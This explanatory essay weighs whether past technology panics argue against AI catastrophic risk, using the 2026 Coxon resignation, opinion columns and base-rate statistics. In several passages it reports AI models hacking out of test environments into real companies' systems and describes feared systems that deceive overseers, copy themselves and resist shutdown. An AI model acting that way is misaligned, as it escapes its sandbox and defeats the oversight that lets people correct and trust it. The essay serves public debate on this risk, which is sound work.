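# Past technology panics as an argument against AI catastrophic risk

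## AI extinction warnings and the columns that dismiss them

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills most or all people, or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Some AI developers, philosophers, forecasters and politicians think the chance is large enough to act on. Many columnists disagree. Those who argue that the risk deserves little or no concern often cite history, noting that people once dreaded printing, electricity, computers, nuclear power, the Y2K bug and overpopulation, and that the world is still here.

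Risk-concerned writers, who think the danger is large enough to act on, disagree considerably about its timing and probability. The core of their warning has four steps.

1. AI systems become more capable than people, including at the work of designing better AI.
2. Those systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. People cannot correct the systems in time.
4. The result is permanent. Most or all people die, or the survivors never regain control.

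Much of the fear is about how fast AI could improve. AI researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a worst case in which this loop runs faster than people can understand or contain it.

The unintended aims arise because engineers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Getting a trained system to pursue the aims its makers intended is called the alignment problem. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that nobody has a reliable method for solving it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported his example, in which models from several developers had recently hacked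 their way out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies without being asked to. Engineers noticed those break-ins and could respond, but the warning concerns later systems that could deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) built without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

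Another fear is that people might use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. The danger in these cases comes from the AI doing what its user wants. Axios counts them under "doom" as well.

### Spring 2023

Most of the dismissive columns appeared around two moments. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote in TIME magazine that he had not signed because he thought the proposal didn't go far enough. He expected that a smarter-than-human AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it.

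Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely. The statement included no argument or timetable, which made it easy to sign and to mock.

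Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, signed the March letter but not the May statement. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why the signatories were working on AI at all if they really believed in the danger. Three years later, reporters were still calling him for a sceptical view.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon posted a seven-message thread on X. He had resigned that day from Anthropic after about four months there and more than two years at OpenAI. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused the two of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the line that headlines quoted, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that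 it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press had expressed fear to him in private.

The rest of the thread focused more on the companies than on the technology. Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's had but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to behave better. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The next evening, he told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was frightened of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of today's models.

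Read strictly, the famous line is Coxon's testimony about what a group of people believe. He was well placed to give it, but he offered little argument in the thread that the belief is correct.

The opening post about the resignation had over 110 million views on the Wednesday, according to Axios, and 169 million by the Sunday, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. The "kill us all" post had 24.1 million when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. Both drew far more views than the earlier resignations that Lichtenberg (2026) uses for comparison in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

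The replies changed the story. Within 90 minutes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not put a number on extinction but called the pace "frankly terrifying". Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. By the weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told CBS News that the industry needed serious safeguards (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*).

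Hubinger's figure is one informed person's degree of belief. It is not based on a count of past events, because there have been none, and a colleague with the same evidence could defend a number several times larger or smaller. Axios fairly notes that people in a laboratory can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger told by an aircraft maker that the chance of a crash was 10% would get off the plane.

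Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points to events over the summer to explain why this resignation drew a stronger reaction than earlier ones. An OpenAI system had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Lichtenberg adds the less flattering reason that the public had already turned against data centres and so was receptive to a warning about the industry. In polls, 71% or more opposed having a data centre built nearby.

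The rejections came quickly too. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He trusted the free market and cooperation with government to limit the harm. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up". Politicians did not divide by party. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, found the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to pause development.

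The most substantial early reply was by Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, on 10 September. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a witness to what people at the two companies think. He also accepted that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but denied that they are superintelligent or trying to take over now, or will be soon. His sharpest complaint was that even if a superintelligent machine had hostile aims and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone. In his view no one has done so with any sophistication, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in the best-known attempt, their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

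This is a serious objection to warnings of literal extinction by 2030. It is weaker against the wider risk, because people could permanently lose control of their future without all dying, and that outcome would be no better if it came later.

AI systems have become more capable since Marcus wrote. Williams (2026), who is sceptical of the fastest scenarios, gathered the evidence in November in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. One standard measure is the length of software task that a leading system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. This year AI systems found thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann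 hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In June Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This evidence bears only on the first step of the warning, because a system can do all this without having any aims of its own.

### Panics, reference classes and base rates

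Columns kept appearing into the autumn. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), wrote of "the current panic", and even Axios, which urged its readers to take the researchers seriously, called the week's events an online panic. Public alarm about a new technology is a technology panic if it is widespread and later looks excessive. Anyone who applies the term to an alarm still in progress therefore assumes that the feared thing will not happen, which is the question in dispute.

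The size of an alarm doesn't show whether the warning is true. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it and spread it further. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so neither the 169 million views nor the feverishness of that week is evidence of whether Coxon was right.

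A columnist who uses old panics to judge a new alarm needs a way of reasoning from past cases, and people use a respectable one every day. Suppose a builder promises a town a new library in 18 months. A councillor could check the promise by going through the plans, the ground survey and the list of suppliers. Or she could set these aside and look up the last twenty public buildings of about that size in the county. If fifteen opened late, and the typical one ran six months over, she should expect the library in about 24 months, however confident the builder sounds.

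The twenty buildings are her reference class, the group of past cases to which she assigns the new case to estimate how likely it is to be late. The base rate of lateness is the share of cases in that class that were late, which is fifteen out of twenty, or 75%.

The method is good because it corrects for the optimism of people close to a project, but its accuracy depends on the class chosen. Suppose this builder put up six of the twenty buildings, and only two of those six were late. The base rate in this smaller class is one in three, and the councillor has to decide whether lateness depends more on the builder or on the county. Counting can't settle that, so she has to know something about why buildings run late. If the project is very unusual, such as a library that floats on a lake, she may have no useful class at all.

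*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a point made by earlier critics of long-range worrying, that the base rate of human extinction is zero. It immediately concedes that the past is only a limited guide to the future. Columnists who dismiss extinction warnings mostly use a different reference class, earlier alarms about technology, and have in mind the share of those alarms that came to nothing. Both arguments skip the four steps, so a columnist can make either one without an opinion on whether machines will outstrip people or whether anyone could switch them off.

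## What columnists infer from earlier technology fears

Columnists draw different conclusions from old fears about technology. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), Kitson's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) and Queen's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) argue that doom forecasts have a record of failure. McGarry, in *In a Word ... Doom*, is confident that people will survive AI because they survived radio. Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) attributes the alarm to paranoia, while a piece in The Washington Times (2026) emphasizes what people gained from earlier inventions. Lind, in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), and Strom, in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026), worry more about what frightened governments will do. James Lewis makes nearly all of these points in *AI and Rumors of Impending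 Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Cal Thomas's syndicated column ran under two headlines, *Will AI Cause Doomsday?* (2026) in The Patriot Post and *Doomsday scenarios over AI should not be taken seriously* (2026) in The Vindicator.

| Author and outlet | Date | Past fears cited | Inference drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patsy McGarry, The Irish Times | 20 April 2026 | Radio, cars, gramophones, television | Doom forecasts have failed |
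| The Washington Times | 13 May 2026 | Movable type, railways, electricity, vaccines, computers | Society adapts and gains |
| Editorial board, Issues & Insights | 11 September 2026 | Overpopulation, exhausted oil reserves, climate change, nuclear winter | Doom forecasts have failed |
| David Strom, HotAir | 16 September 2026 | Y2K, climate change, Covid | Acting on the alarm does harm |
| George Pitcher, A Word to the Wise | 17 September 2026 | A network-security program, Y2K, nuclear energy, Covid vaccines | The fear is psychological; society adapts |
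| Cal Thomas, The Patriot Post and The Vindicator | 17 and 22 September 2026 | The Maya calendar, Halley's Comet, religious prophecies, climate change | Doom forecasts have failed, though caution is wise |
| Niall Kitson, TechCentral.ie | 18 September 2026 | Early computers, genetically modified food, runaway nanomachines | Doom forecasts have failed |
| Michael Lind, UnHerd | 24 September 2026 | Covid | Acting on the alarm does harm |
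| Chris Queen, PJ Media | 1 October 2026 | Earlier technology panics in general | Doom forecasts have failed |
| James A. Lewis, CSIS | Undated | Famine, overpopulation, pandemics, peak oil, automation | Doom forecasts have failed; the fear is psychological; society adapts; acting on the alarm does harm |

Writers who argue from this history make five separate claims.

1. Forecasts of doom have failed before, so this one will fail.
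2. The fear comes from human psychology and not from the technology.
3. Society adapts to new technology and gains on balance.
4. Nobody can foresee what a technology will do.
5. Acting on a false alarm does harm.

Only the claim about failed forecasts is a base-rate argument, the inference that AI doom is improbable because earlier predictions of doom failed. It is also the most common claim in the table, and academics make it too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) lists eminent people who wrongly expected another world war. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron recalls the atomic scientists who warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Columnists less often make the claim about unpredictability, which the economist Tyler Cowen has drawn from the history of printing.

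Columnists can draw opposite conclusions from the same case. Strom groups Y2K with the panics that gave elites an excuse for more control. Pitcher, who worked on Y2K in the British Cabinet Office, says that no aircraft crashed "because we were on top of it". If Pitcher is right, Y2K is a poor example of a false alarm, because the harm would have occurred if nobody had acted on the warning. Columnists also treat nuclear fears differently. Issues & Insights includes nuclear winter among the scares that came to nothing. CSIS's Lewis says that every panic in the series proved wrong, but also that nuclear war posed a real existential threat.

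The Issues & Insights editorial opens by attributing to Coxon the words "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could, and the editorial quotes him correctly a few lines later. But the opening version presents his report of other people's belief as his own forecast, which makes it look more like the failed forecast of mass starvation that follows.

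These ten examples don't show how common each inference is, or how columnists as a whole divide. Seven of the ten appeared in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, and most come from opinion sites, although The Irish Times and The Washington Times are national newspapers. A systematic count would also have to count each syndicated column only once. Thomas's column, for example, appeared a third time in a Michigan paper, as Daily Press' *Will AI cause Doomsday?* (2026). Counting headlines wouldn't work either, because a headline can be more dismissive than the column. The Vindicator's headline dismisses the scenarios outright, while Thomas's closing paragraph begins "AI should be taken seriously".

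### When the origin of a fear counts against it

Lewis writes in his CSIS commentary that the question about claims of AI catastrophe is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why people make them at all. He argues that films made after 1945 taught audiences to expect uncontrolled science to destroy them, and that 9/11, the 2008 financial crisis and a string of lost wars undermined confidence that democracies could manage change. He also argues that the internet rewards whoever tells the most frightening story.

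AI could be dangerous even if all of this is true. Lewis assumes that the worriers are wrong and then explains how they went wrong, so his explanation can't count as evidence that they are wrong. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from.

The origin of a warning does sometimes matter, though. Suppose a man has told his neighbours every spring for twenty years that the dam above their town is about to burst, ever since a flood frightened him as a child. If his word is all they have, they can reasonably give it no weight, because he would say the same thing whether the dam was sound or not. But if he also brings a photograph of a crack, his childhood no longer matters much, because an engineer can inspect the crack.

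Even when the man's word is worthless, it doesn't make the dam safe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reason:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

If the man is certain to give his warning whether or not the dam is failing, the fraction equals one, and neighbours who had put the chance of a burst at 2% should leave it at 2%. They could treat his alarm as a sign of safety only if they thought he was less likely to raise it when the dam was failing. None of the columnists claims that people panic less about real dangers than about imaginary ones.

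The psychological argument therefore weakens evidence that consists only of people's fears, and the case for AI catastrophic risk includes a good deal of that. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 10% or more. If a culture full of apocalypse stories would have produced those answers anyway, they are weak evidence of the risk. The argument doesn't bear on the four steps of the warning, which anyone can examine regardless of who first thought of them.

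Ben Landau-Taylor gives a fuller account of where such fears come from in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He thinks the demand for technological apocalypses greatly exceeds the supply, and he describes how a typical fear spreads. Intellectuals notice a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then make looser assumptions and vividly describe the disaster happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. After waiting twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest.

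This pattern seems to me too familiar to dismiss, and Landau-Taylor applies it to AI with some force. He says that forecasters leap from showing that a disaster is possible to announcing that it is near, and he sees no reason to think surveys of researchers can predict when superhuman AI will arrive. But his objection to the leap is about the forecasters' reasoning, so it would be just as good if nobody had ever feared a technology before. Landau-Taylor accepts this and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

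He also thinks people usually abandon an apocalypse because they get tired of waiting, and seldom because anyone has refuted it. If so, the fading of a fear is weak evidence that it was baseless. A text on the Genetic Literacy Project site describes a more flattering "Tech Panic Cycle", in which people use the new tool, discover that the alarmists exaggerated and move on. Its example is a pair of articles in Wired, "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us" from 2000 and a supposedly calmer sequel eight years later, "Why the Future Still Needs Us A While Longer". The second title still implies that the future will eventually not need us, so it hardly retracts the first.

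The dates count against the idea that the fear is simply part of human nature. McGarry writes that each generation passes on the end of the world to the next, and a later column in the same series, The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), calls it one of humanity's oldest cries. But in Palladium, Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the 1770s, when the Industrial Revolution was under way, or in the 1860s, when trains and mass production were changing city life. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first balloons, he realised that air power would transform war and hoped this might persuade kings that war was foolish. The popular fear took hold only after the First World War, when industrial weapons had killed millions. Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment had affected believers in similar ways long before, so psychology surely plays a part. Still,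 the timing suggests that people were also responding to something real about the weapons.

*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) looks closely at the 1920s. Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of extinction fears at Bates College, interprets such panics partly as elites' anxiety about losing their place. In 1924 Winston Churchill, then out of Parliament and gloomy, published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?". He wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day "blast a township at a stroke". The next year, the biologist J.B.S. Haldane wrote about the destructive forces inside the atom.

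Both men wrote about twenty years before Hiroshima. Their mood may explain why they expected the worst, and humanity has so far escaped the extermination they feared. But they were right that such a weapon was coming, and a reader in 1925 who dismissed them as gloomy would have missed their most important point.

Harper writes that some past panics arose from faulty science and others, including the nuclear scares of the Cold War, from real threats. He doesn't use this history to dismiss AI catastrophic risk. He wants governments to take AI seriously and fund work on it, without believing that people are too selfish or violent to save themselves.

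A dispute this autumn involved both why people fear AI and whether they are right to. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. In September, Alexander accused Steven Pinker, the psychologist and author, of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, rejected the accusation. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, but agreed that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responded to Pinker's doubts about superintelligence. He argued that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than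 the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect this to stop just short of human level. Evidence can help resolve this disagreement, which concerns the first step of the warning, that AI will become superintelligent.

### Whether people can adapt after the first failure

Columnists who make the adaptation argument concede more than those who make the psychological one, because they can say that society adapted to cars without claiming that cars were harmless. The Washington Times piece lists farming, iron, steam engines, electricity and computers, and says the real question is whether technology leaves people better off. CSIS's Lewis makes the same case about work. People have feared mass unemployment from machines since the Luddites, textile workers who broke machinery in the early nineteenth century, but Lewis says automation has always created more jobs than it destroyed.

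Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a scholarly version of the columnists' argument. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. They expect it to have a large impact but object to both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as a separate species.

Much of the adaptation in these examples happened by trial and error. After a boiler explodes and kills several people, investigators work out why, engineers strengthen the next boiler, and a government may then require every factory to do the same. This process works only if someone is left to investigate, the survivors can change the machine, and they have enough time to do so before the next failure. These conditions are easy to overlook because earlier technologies nearly always met them. When McGarry says "we've survived" the car, he means society as a whole. Many people died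 in crashes, and their deaths are part of how others learned to build safer cars and roads.

An AI catastrophe is by definition a failure that kills the people who would learn from it or takes away their control. This is why Yudkowsky insists, in Palladium's summary, that researchers must align a sufficiently intelligent system completely on the first try. They could make many mistakes with weaker systems beforehand, but once a system can stop people from correcting it, they can't use its failure to build a better one.

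A sceptic can reply that the first failure is very unlikely to be fatal. Weak systems come before strong ones, and they fail in ways that people survive, as when AI systems broke out of their test environments and engineers noticed. On this view, developers will have had years of practice by the time anyone builds a dangerous system. Writers concerned about AI risk answer that practice on systems that can't resist correction may not carry over to systems that can. A model that has learned to deceive its overseers could pass every test based on earlier failures.

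The disagreement is over whether dangerous AI will give clear, survivable warnings that resemble the final danger closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. I-beams and boilers can't settle this, because they behaved the same whether or not an inspector was watching, and an AI might not. If AI will give such warnings, past adaptation is encouraging. Otherwise, it matters very little how many earlier technologies people mastered by trial and error.

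People can also adapt before anything goes wrong, which is a better hope, and they did so in several of the sceptics' own examples. Pitcher recalls SATAN, a 1990s program for finding weaknesses in computer networks. Commentators expected it to cause fraud and chaos in the financial markets, and he says it didn't, because it was "a controlled tool". He expects regulated markets to make AI safe much as they did nuclear power stations. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem, but adds that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements during the 1970s.

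In these cases, regulators and engineers took the danger seriously and did something about it. The cases support the view that people can manage a hazardous technology if they work at it, which is not a reason to leave the hazard alone.

Another problem with the claim that society gains on balance is that it describes only a total. Vaccines and electricity did far more good than harm, and AI may cure diseases that nothing else could. But the gains from earlier technologies can't compensate people for losing everything to a later one. A technology can have a large average benefit and still carry a small chance of ruin, and the argument from adaptation includes no estimate of that chance.

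### Weighing a false alarm against a missed one

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still think the alarm will do more damage than the technology. In his letter to Alexander, Pinker writes that the dangers are real but doomerism may be counterproductive. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) calls for pausing the panic instead of AI. CSIS's Lewis worries that rules written in response to exaggerated fears will hold back economies and hurt poorer people more than elites.

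Lind argues that rushed regulation is bad regulation. He thinks existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI, and he is pleased that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, take similar positions. In his view, "There is no 'one' AI", only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, defence and so on, so each sector's rules should cover its own uses. This approach is sensible for a faulty medical device but harder to apply to a general system that acts across many sectors at once. Ordinary liability law also relies heavily on penalties after the harm, and a company can't lose more than it owns, even if its product kills many people.

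Covid is an odd example of a false alarm. CSIS's commentary lists a pundit's 2019 warning that tens of millions would die quickly in the next pandemic as a failed prophecy, but it also puts Covid's death toll at 7 million over three years. By that count, the pundit overstated the deaths, but a pandemic did come. Critics of lockdowns or school closures can argue that governments overreacted to Covid. Even so, the danger was real, and an overreaction to it would not show whether the danger from AI is real.

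The trade-off between the two mistakes is easier to see with some simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, *r* the share of that chance which a precaution would remove, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On expected value, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 1% of one year's world output, and that the loss from a catastrophe would be fifty years of world output, not counting the value of the lives lost. The precaution is worth its cost if *p* is above 0.2%. For someone who shares Hubinger's view that *p* is at least 10%, the expected benefit is at least fifty times the cost. But if an equally effective precaution cost half a year's output, it would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 10%, and many people who are worried about AI would turn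 it down.

These numbers are only illustrative, and I would not rely on the fifty years. They do show that the two errors are unequal, because a catastrophe does so much more harm than a modest precaution that it can be reasonable to accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real danger. They also show why "better safe than sorry" isn't enough, since a burdensome precaution needs much stronger justification. If *L* can grow without limit, the formula justifies almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any tiny risk, which is a good reason to distrust it at the extremes.

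The sceptics' best point concerns *r*. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, Lowry (2026) argues that the United States couldn't trust a deal with China to slow research, because it might fall behind and lack the AI it needed to defend itself. He compares AI to the film "The Terminator", not to any past panic. Strom objects that regulation would serve elites instead of the public. If a measure puts less careful developers ahead, *r* is negative and the measure makes catastrophe more likely, however large *p* is.

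That objection has to be argued separately for each measure. It doesn't rule out precautions that would help whoever is ahead, and Lowry himself thinks people will need safeguards to keep much more advanced AI from compromising nuclear weapons and biological laboratories.

The effects of a false alarm aren't always easy to undo, either. A government may take years to repeal a bad rule, and a patient who dies waiting for a delayed treatment has lost as much as any other victim. Thomas reports in The Patriot Post that Trump doesn't want to limit AI's potential to cure disease. The harm from delayed treatments is real and belongs in *C*, but the rest of humanity survives it and can later lift the restrictions that cause it.

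Panic does harm apart from any rules it prompts. Harper argues that people who are certain of doom feel no duty to prevent it, so their despair makes disaster more likely. He wants them to give up the certainty and act. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Armies did not use chemical weapons on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may have restrained them more than the treaty did, but the alarm had led to a precaution with few drawbacks that would have been worth having even if Churchill was wrong about extinction.

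## The argument from failed predictions, step by step

Columnists seldom write out the base-rate argument in full. Lewis comes closest in his CSIS commentary, which makes AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and dismisses the existential threat as having "no basis in fact". algon33, in *The doomers were right*, paraphrases a popular version, in which the path of new technology is "lined with skulls of would be doomsayers". As a set of premises, the argument is:

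1. The warning about AI belongs to the class of doom predictions.
2. Nearly all earlier predictions in that class failed.
3. Nothing else known about AI outweighs that record.
4. So the probability of an AI catastrophe is negligible.

Premise 1 depends on what people actually feared from printing, electricity and computers, and on whether AI resembles those technologies in relevant ways. Predictions about mass starvation, Y2K and nuclear war test premise 2. Some predictions may have failed only because people acted on them, and a correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to record it. Premise 3 is about AI itself, including what current systems can do, how they behave in tests and how well anyone has predicted their progress.

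Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that an AI catastrophe is unlikely needs to include a probability. A one-in-twenty event and a one-in-a-million event are both unlikely, but people take precautions only against the first.

### From a run of failures to a probability

Suppose that *n* predictions of doom have all failed. The simplest estimate of the probability that the next one will come true is the share that have come true so far, which is zero. But with this method, someone who had seen only three predictions fail would be certain that the fourth would fail too.

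The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method in the eighteenth century, using the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that each case has the same unknown chance of turning out a given way, and that before anyone has seen a case, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. (Statisticians call this second assumption a uniform prior.) The answer, known as the rule of succession, is what someone would get by adding two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure, and then taking the share of successes:

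chance that the next prediction comes true = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

After 20 failures the chance is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, and after 100 it is about 1%. A columnist would need 998 failed predictions to get it down to 0.1%.

People who monitor the safety of medicines use a similar rule of thumb. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of *n* patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3 ÷ *n*. That is 15% for 20 patients and 3% for 100. The true risk may be far lower, but a trial in which none of 20 patients had a heart attack doesn't prove that the drug never causes one.

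Laplace's rule is also less comforting when applied to a longer run of predictions. After 20 failures, it gives only an even chance that the next 21 predictions will all fail. Anyone who uses it to dismiss the AI warning should therefore expect some later warning to come true.

Laplace's rule requires independent cases of a single kind, and it's hard to say what counts as one case. In Landau-Taylor's history in Palladium, the fear of nuclear weapons took three forms after 1945, first blasts, then fallout and then nuclear winter. The fear of industry took four: overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The rule gives the next prediction an 11% chance of coming true if these count as seven failed predictions, and a 25% chance if they count as two. The predictions weren't independent either, since Paul Ehrlich, who popularised the overpopulation forecast, was later a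 chief organiser of the campaign about nuclear winter.

The uniform prior is harder to defend. It implies that before the first case, the chance of doom was 50%. In the 2021 *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, Tom Davidson wrote that he thought 50% on the first trial was implausibly high. He added that the rule assigns this 50% whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years. He was estimating when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task, not whether it would kill them, but his objection helps the columnists, because a lower starting probability usually leads to a lower final one.

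In 1932, the biologist J.B.S. Haldane proposed another alternative, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains. He gave a probability of one half to a universal law, which here would be that predictions of doom never come true, and the other half to Laplace's assumption. After *n* failed predictions, the chance that the law is false has fallen to 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If it is false, the chance that the next prediction comes true is also 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Multiplying the two gives the overall chance that the next prediction comes true, 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)².

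| Starting assumption | Before any cases | After 20 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: every chance equally likely | 50% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Jeffreys: more weight on chances near 0 and 100% | 50% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| First case has a 1 in 100 chance | 1% | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| First case has a 1 in 1,000 chance | 0.1% | 0.098% | 0.091% |
| Haldane: half on "never", half on Laplace | 25% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
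| Half on "never", half on a first chance of 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.17% |

Haldane's rule is the most favourable to the columnists when the record is long. But it starts from a one-half probability that no doom prediction will ever come true, however powerful the technology. Wagenmakers and his co-authors illustrate the rule with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A mathematical statement can hold without exception, so it makes sense to give that possibility a substantial probability. It's much harder to see what would guarantee that no technology ever destroys its makers. Lewis accepts that nuclear war posed an existential threat, so he could hardly believe in such a guarantee.

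Surprisingly, after 100 failures the last row of the table still gives a probability of doom about 17 times higher than Haldane's row, although it starts with the same even chance of a universal law and a much lower chance of doom if the law is false. A hundred failures would be very unlikely if the initial chance of doom were even, so they are strong evidence for Haldane's law. They are only weak evidence that the chance is zero rather than around 1%, because a long run of failures would be much less surprising at 1%. Davidson found the same effect in his own forecasts.

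The same 20 failures can therefore support an estimate anywhere from about 4.5% down to 0.1%, depending on the starting assumption. In the row that starts at 1 in 1,000, the record barely changes the estimate. A columnist who ends up there believed from the start that the risk was tiny, and needs a reason for that belief other than the failures. That reason would have to come from knowledge of AI or of how technologies cause harm, which is the evidence premise 3 sets aside.

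### What an alarm tells people who often panic

Laplace's rule uses only the record of alarms. It doesn't account for how often people raise an alarm about safe technologies compared with dangerous ones.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new technologies (1%) are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and that people raise the alarm about 9 of those 10. The chance that any particular alarm is right depends on how many of the 990 safe technologies also raise alarm.

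| Share of safe technologies that cause alarm | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 891 | 9 | 1% |
| 30% | 297 | 9 | 2.9% |
| 5% | about 50 | 9 | 15% |

If people panic about every new technology, whether or not it is dangerous, their alarm about AI is not evidence either way. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% before hearing the alarm should still put it at 1% afterward. Showing that people panic about everything is therefore a reason to disregard their alarm, but not a reason to lower the estimate below 1%.

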